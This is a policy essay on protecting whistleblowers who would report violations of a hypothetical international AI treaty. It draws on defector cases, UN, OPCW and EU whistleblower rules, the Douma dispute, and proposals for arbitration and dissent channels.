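Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors, and Iraq responded by handing over a huge collection of documents. But Kamel had no political future in exile, and his hosts grew tired of him. He returned in February 1996 after Saddam promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

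Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. American officials said he had come willingly and that the CIA had set aside about $5 million for him. Amiri said the CIA had kidnapped him. His wife and young son were still in Iran, and he went back in July 2010. Iran hanged him in 2016.

Both men were physically safe until they chose to return, so guards and money are not enough to make a defector stay. Family ties don't always draw defectors back, since Rodchenkov also left his family behind and has not returned. These cases don't show how often relocation fails, because intelligence services rarely talk about defectors who live quietly.

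### Beri and Baker's 30 cases

In March 2026, Beri and Baker proposed giving S visas to AI whistleblowers from other countries in their study *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American support group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent up to three hours on most cases, using interviews and news reports to record details such as motives and retaliation.

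Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only known cases, and the higher one also includes cases with unclear evidence. Four whistleblowers (13%) are known to have received death threats, and the share could be as high as 23%. Three of the four worked for private companies, so the danger does not come only from governments.

In 1997, Christoph Meili, a guard at a Swiss bank, saved Holocaust-era records from the shredder. Swiss prosecutors investigated him for breaking bank secrecy, and he left for the United States. Congress passed a private law to give him and his family permanent residence, but few whistleblowers could count on that much attention.

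The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known, and 73% of the cases happened in the United States. It leaves out people who stayed silent, so it cannot show whether a visa would have changed their minds. It is also small. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, four death threats would be consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 30%. The study is good evidence that some whistleblowers need physical protection, but weak evidence of how many foreign AI whistleblowers would.

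Beri and Baker use export control violations as their example for the visa, which fits because these violations are crimes under US law. Congress would have to change the law for the visa to cover treaty breaches.

### Recruitment, invention and skills

State A would say that a rival had recruited the engineer, and if the engineer was relocated under the CIA's power, it might be right. Even Blix's inspectors faced pressure to act as recruiters. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that some American officials wanted them to remove weapons experts by force. Suspicion of recruitment would also weaken the engineer's claim to have acted in good faith. As with rewards, a host could reduce this suspicion by offering everyone the same published terms.

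People may also invent information in the hope of being relocated. Curveball told his false story about mobile laboratories while seeking asylum in Germany. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm unless they are believed, and point out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission already sorts through tens of thousands of tips a year. But the commission can demand records from American companies, whereas an inspection body would find it much harder to check a claim about a state's secret site.

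The S visa makes permanent residence depend on a successful case, which gives an informant a reason to exaggerate. A better rule would grant temporary safety to anyone in danger who had reasonable grounds for the report. It would grant permanent residence once officials had checked that the person was honest, even if inspectors found no violation.

State B's laboratories would want to hire the engineer even if the report were worthless, a problem that most criminal informants do not present. The Soviet Scientists Act admitted experts partly to keep them from working for others, but State A would see a similar scheme for AI as an attempt to take its best people. The treaty could bar relocated people from frontier AI work for a few years and pay them a salary during that time. The salary would have to be generous, because their skills would quickly go out of date.

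### A treaty body or a neutral host

A treaty body could choose whom to relocate based on the danger they face rather than their usefulness to one government. Like the International Criminal Court, it would need states to take these people in, and Blix's experience suggests that it should arrange this before it receives its first report.

A neutral state with no frontier AI laboratories would gain little from the engineer's skills, so its offer of relocation would look less like recruitment. But State A could threaten a small country's trade, and the country's police might have little experience protecting people from foreign agents. Several host countries would be harder to pressure than one. The treaty body could decide who qualifies and keep the destination secret, while the hosts provide residence and security.

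Each host would also have to promise not to question the engineer about State A's other secrets. The host's intelligence service would be tempted to break that promise, so the engineer should have a lawyer paid by the treaty body and the right to move to another host. Relatives should be able to leave before State A learns who made the report.

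## Whistleblowers on the staff of international organizations

The engineer's evidence is useful only if the inspection body's staff can act on it, and they have little protection if their superiors suppress it. Suppose an inspector confirms that the hidden run took place, but the body's director, under pressure from State A, leaves the finding out of the official report. The inspector protests, and the director fires them. The courts of State B, where the body has its headquarters, will normally refuse to hear the inspector's case.

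### Immunity from national courts

States exempt international organizations from national courts so that no single government can control them through its judges. An inspection body needs this immunity more than most, since a state under inspection could otherwise ask its own courts to block a report. But the immunity also covers disputes with staff.

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked from 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, under contracts with outside firms. When the contracts ended in 1990, they claimed that German law on temporary staff had made them the agency's employees. German labour courts rejected the case because the agency was immune from suit.

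In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the right to a court. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The court thought they did, because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or sued the firms that had supplied them to the agency.

This is a fairly low standard. The judges left it to the appeals board to decide whether the two men counted as staff, so the board might have turned them away too. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed in the Srebrenica massacre, although the relatives had no other way to sue the UN. The fired inspector would therefore have little chance of getting a national court to hear the case if the inspection body had any working tribunal.

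UN employees can challenge a dismissal before the UN Dispute Tribunal and then the UN Appeals Tribunal. Many other organizations use a tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, including the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspection body for the Chemical Weapons Convention. These tribunals have independent judges, but an employee who wins may not get the job back. If the UN Dispute Tribunal overturns a dismissal, the UN can choose to pay compensation instead of reinstating the employee, normally no more than two years' salary.

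### The UN's rules, step by step

The UN Secretariat's current rules are in the secretary-general's bulletin *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (November 2017). They protect staff, interns, volunteers and contractors who report misconduct or cooperate with an authorized audit or investigation. The person must act in good faith and provide information that supports a reasonable belief that misconduct occurred. If the inspection body had the same rules, the inspector would have to show that the director broke a rule by omitting the finding, because a disagreement over evidence is not misconduct in itself.

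People must normally report inside the organization. The bulletin protects an outside report only if it meets three conditions:

- The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or violations of national or international law.
- Internal channels are unusable because the person has grounds to expect retaliation, someone would probably conceal or destroy the evidence, or the UN has not told the person in writing about the status of an earlier report within six months.
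- The person accepts no payment or other benefit for the report.

A hidden training run that breaks a treaty could meet the first condition. But the director could block the six-month route simply by writing that the matter is under review. Tribunals also expect the employee to prove that the exception applies. In June 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal decided *Ernest Edward Hunt v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), about a former pension fund employee who had secretly given a reporter information about an investment. According to a United Nations summary, Hunt lost because he had not shown that the disclosure was a protected activity.

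Someone who suffers retaliation can ask the UN Ethics Office for protection. The office first checks whether the person made a protected report and whether it contributed to the alleged retaliation. If both seem true, UN investigators examine the case, and the administration must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The office then reviews the investigators' findings and can recommend a remedy, such as reinstatement or a transfer, but management decides whether to adopt it.

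The United Nations' *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) reports that the office served about 46,800 people in 2025 and received 284 enquiries about retaliation, up from 219 the year before. The office completed 49 first reviews and found apparent retaliation in 10 of them. It also received 10 investigation reports, some on older cases, and concluded that retaliation had occurred in five. From 2021 to 2025 it completed 223 first reviews and confirmed retaliation 14 times.

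These figures could mean that most complaints are weak or that the first review is too strict. Second reviews provide some evidence about which is true. In 2025 a reviewer from another UN agency upheld 17 of the Ethics Office's decisions and overturned two. But the office's own director overturned four of the 10 decisions he reviewed from other UN agencies' ethics offices, so protection may depend considerably on which agency employs the whistleblower.

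The Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's external oversight body, had already found such differences in a review of 28 UN organizations that it finished in December 2017. Devex's *UN's lack of protection for whistleblowers* says the unit described their policies as inconsistent and limited in practice, and found that staff who witnessed misconduct were unlikely to report it. The unit's full report, *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018), recommended a separate channel for allegations against an organization's head and an outside appeal when an ethics office finds no apparent case. The inspector would need both because they are accusing the director.

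### Kompass and Wasserstrom

In July 2014, Anders Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats an internal report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French and other peacekeepers. France, unlike the UN, could prosecute its own soldiers. The UN suspended Kompass in April 2015 for passing on confidential information that identified victims, but a UN judge lifted the suspension within weeks.

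After newspapers reported the abuse, the UN appointed an independent panel. In December 2015 the panel called the UN's response to the children's accounts a "gross institutional failure" and found that Kompass had not exceeded his authority. UN investigators cleared him the next month, but he resigned later in 2016, saying nobody had been held accountable for the UN's conduct. French judges closed the criminal case in 2017 without charges.

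James Wasserstrom, an American who oversaw public utilities for the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected kickbacks involving senior UN officials in 2007. The mission closed his office and ended his job. UN police detained him at the border and searched his home, and the mission posted his photograph at its gates to keep him out. The UN Ethics Office found apparent retaliation but dropped the case after an investigation.

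The UN Dispute Tribunal ruled for Wasserstrom in 2012 and later awarded him $50,000 plus legal costs, far less than the millions he had sought. In 2014 the appeals tribunal overturned the ruling and the compensation because the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which staff cannot challenge. The appeals tribunal repeated this rule in July 2025 in a case brought by Emma Reilly (United Nations, 2025). A whistleblower who is dismissed can still challenge the dismissal, but cannot ask a judge to correct the Ethics Office's mistake.

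### Emma Reilly and the names of activists

Reilly, a human rights officer in the same office as Kompass, says that from 2013 she tried to stop colleagues from giving Chinese diplomats the names of activists due to attend the UN Human Rights Council. She argued that sharing the names endangered the activists and their relatives in China.

The human rights office gave a different account in 2017. It said governments often asked whether particular people would attend, and that it confirmed names only once accreditation was formally under way and there was no obvious security risk. Officials later said the practice had ended in 2015, but Reilly testified that the UN's lawyers had told a tribunal it had not. A UN panel found insufficient evidence for her complaints of misconduct against two senior officials.

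In May 2019 a UN tribunal found that the administration had unlawfully failed to act on one of Reilly's complaints, according to the South China Morning Post's *What to do when the UN human rights office may have violated*. Reilly told the British Parliament in *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People’s Republic of China (PRC)* that the UN formally recognized her in July 2020 as a whistleblower who had suffered retaliation. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General* says that the UN later withdrew her protected status.

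In June 2020 a senior official told Reilly in writing that she was not authorized to discuss the matter with governments or the media. She continued, believing that international law required her to disobey. She wrote to the EU and several governments, gave interviews, and posted or shared more than 300 tweets. The UN dismissed her in November 2021, with pay in place of notice and half the usual termination payment.

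In *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), a United Nations Dispute Tribunal judge upheld Reilly's dismissal. The judge decided only whether the punishment was lawful, not whether the office had wrongly shared the names. Some of Reilly's letters went to governments that had citizens on the lists and, she said, did not know about the practice. Those governments had a strong reason to want this information, but UN rules gave staff no clear right to send it to them.

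### The Douma dispute

On April 7, 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus, in what the United States, Britain and France called a chemical attack by the Syrian government. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force.

Two OPCW inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, objected to how the organization had reached its findings. Henderson argued in an engineering assessment, which appeared online in May 2019, that someone had probably placed two gas cylinders by hand instead of dropping them from the air. Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft report, complained that the final report left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, who had said in June 2018 that the victims' symptoms did not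 fit chlorine. Whelan (2026) says he was challenging the investigation's scientific bias, not whether an attack had necessarily happened.

According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), both men had incomplete information. Henderson was not a member of the mission, and he gave secret files to university professors after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report and left the organization before the mission did most of its analysis. The OPCW accused both of serious breaches of confidentiality but did not find enough evidence that either had put Henderson's assessment online.

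Whelan appealed to the ILO's tribunal, which ruled in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had initially sought, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), an article critical of the inspectors. According to Maté (2026), a journalist who supports Whelan, the OPCW told the tribunal that information from toxicologists "was not included in the Final Report".

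The tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma, so its ruling does not support claims that rebels staged the attack. The omission also does not show that the OPCW reached the wrong conclusion. Whelan's own draft had not ruled out a chemical attack, and a toxicologist consulted for the 2023 report found the symptoms broadly consistent with very concentrated chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only witness accounts and did not address the foam visible on the victims' faces in videos. Whelan's complaint about procedure was still reasonable, because a report that rejects an expert opinion on the cause of death should mention that opinion and explain why it was rejected.

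### When the suppressed finding is itself secret

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave, and only the director-general can authorize disclosure. According to Maté, one of the OPCW's complaints was that Whelan had put highly classified information in letters to the director-general himself. In a serious case, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the director-general lift a staff member's immunity, which would allow a national prosecutor to bring charges. If the invented inspection body had the same rules, the director who suppressed the finding could decide whether anyone else learned of it and whether the inspector who revealed it could be prosecuted.

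International organizations have good reasons for strict secrecy. Governments would not let inspectors into a laboratory if its methods might appear online, and witnesses may be in danger if their names leak. Hostile states can also exploit internal disputes. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian agents trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network, and Russia regularly promoted claims that attacks in Syria, its ally, were fake.

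A secrecy rule that covers every classified document also covers evidence that the organization has hidden a violation. After the Douma leaks, the OPCW announced more confidentiality training, annual declarations by staff and a review of its secrecy rules. These measures did not include a way for inspectors to challenge a finding. That leaves a dissenting inspector to choose between silence and a leak, which gives the public only part of the evidence.

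### The rules for EU officials

Officials at the EU's AI Office, which receives reports under the AI Act through its whistleblower tool, work under the EU Staff Regulations. The EU added whistleblower rules to those regulations in 2004. A few years earlier, the auditor Paul van Buitenen had given members of the European Parliament evidence of fraud and mismanagement in the European Commission. The Commission suspended him on half pay, but the affair contributed to the resignation of all the commissioners in 1999.

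Article 22a requires officials to report possible illegal activity that harms the EU's interests, or serious breaches of duty by colleagues, to a superior or directly to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Article 22b also protects reports to the heads of the Commission, Parliament, Council or Court of Auditors, or to the European Ombudsman. To be protected under Article 22b, the official must honestly and reasonably believe the information is substantially true, and must first have given OLAF or their own institution time to act.

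| | UN Secretariat | OPCW | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected outside recipients | Anyone, if the report meets the three conditions | None without the director-general's authorization | Heads of four EU institutions and the Ombudsman |
| Who hears a staff member's case | UN tribunals | ILO tribunal | EU General Court |

The EU's list gives officials more certainty than the UN's conditions, because they know in advance who may receive a report. They can also take their case to an ordinary EU court. But the institution can set its own deadline for acting on a report, and every recipient on the list belongs to the EU. An AI Office official who found that superiors were hiding a member state's treaty violation would therefore have no protected way to tell the treaty's inspection body.

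### Proposed reforms

Campaigners have long called for outside arbitration, in which an arbitrator accepted by both sides decides whether retaliation occurred. This would suit the inspector's case because neither the director nor a national judge would control the outcome. Organizations object that arbitrators may reach inconsistent decisions and would have to see secret files. A treaty could reduce both problems by naming a small group of arbitrators with security clearance. It should also let them order reinstatement.

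Governments can also put pressure on organizations by withholding money. After cases such as Wasserstrom's, the US Congress passed a law that held back 15% of American contributions to an international organization unless the secretary of state reported that the organization had adopted best practices for protecting whistleblowers, including access to outside arbitration. By April 2017 the United States had used the law only once, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017).

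Such a condition is riskier for an inspection body, because a large contributor could use it to influence an inspection of its own laboratories. The OPCW has faced strong political pressure before. In 2002 its members removed its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* later found his removal unlawful. It would be safer if all treaty parties applied the same funding condition and independent auditors decided whether the body meets it.

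Inspectors also need a defined route to the member states. In 2019 a panel sympathetic to Whelan said the Douma investigators should be able to present differing views in a forum of the OPCW's members. An AI treaty could let any inspector send a written dissent to a small group of technical experts from several countries other than the one under inspection. The secrecy agreement would name these experts as authorized recipients, so sending them the dissent would not breach it.

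The experts would see the full evidence, including anything collected after the inspector left, and would have to answer within a fixed time. A state could still use a dissent to cast doubt on a sound finding, as Russia did with the Douma leaks. The organization should therefore publish its official report while the experts consider the dissent, and note in the report that a dissent exists. If the experts found that the director had hidden evidence of a violation, they would remove anything that could identify the engineer and send the evidence to all the treaty parties.
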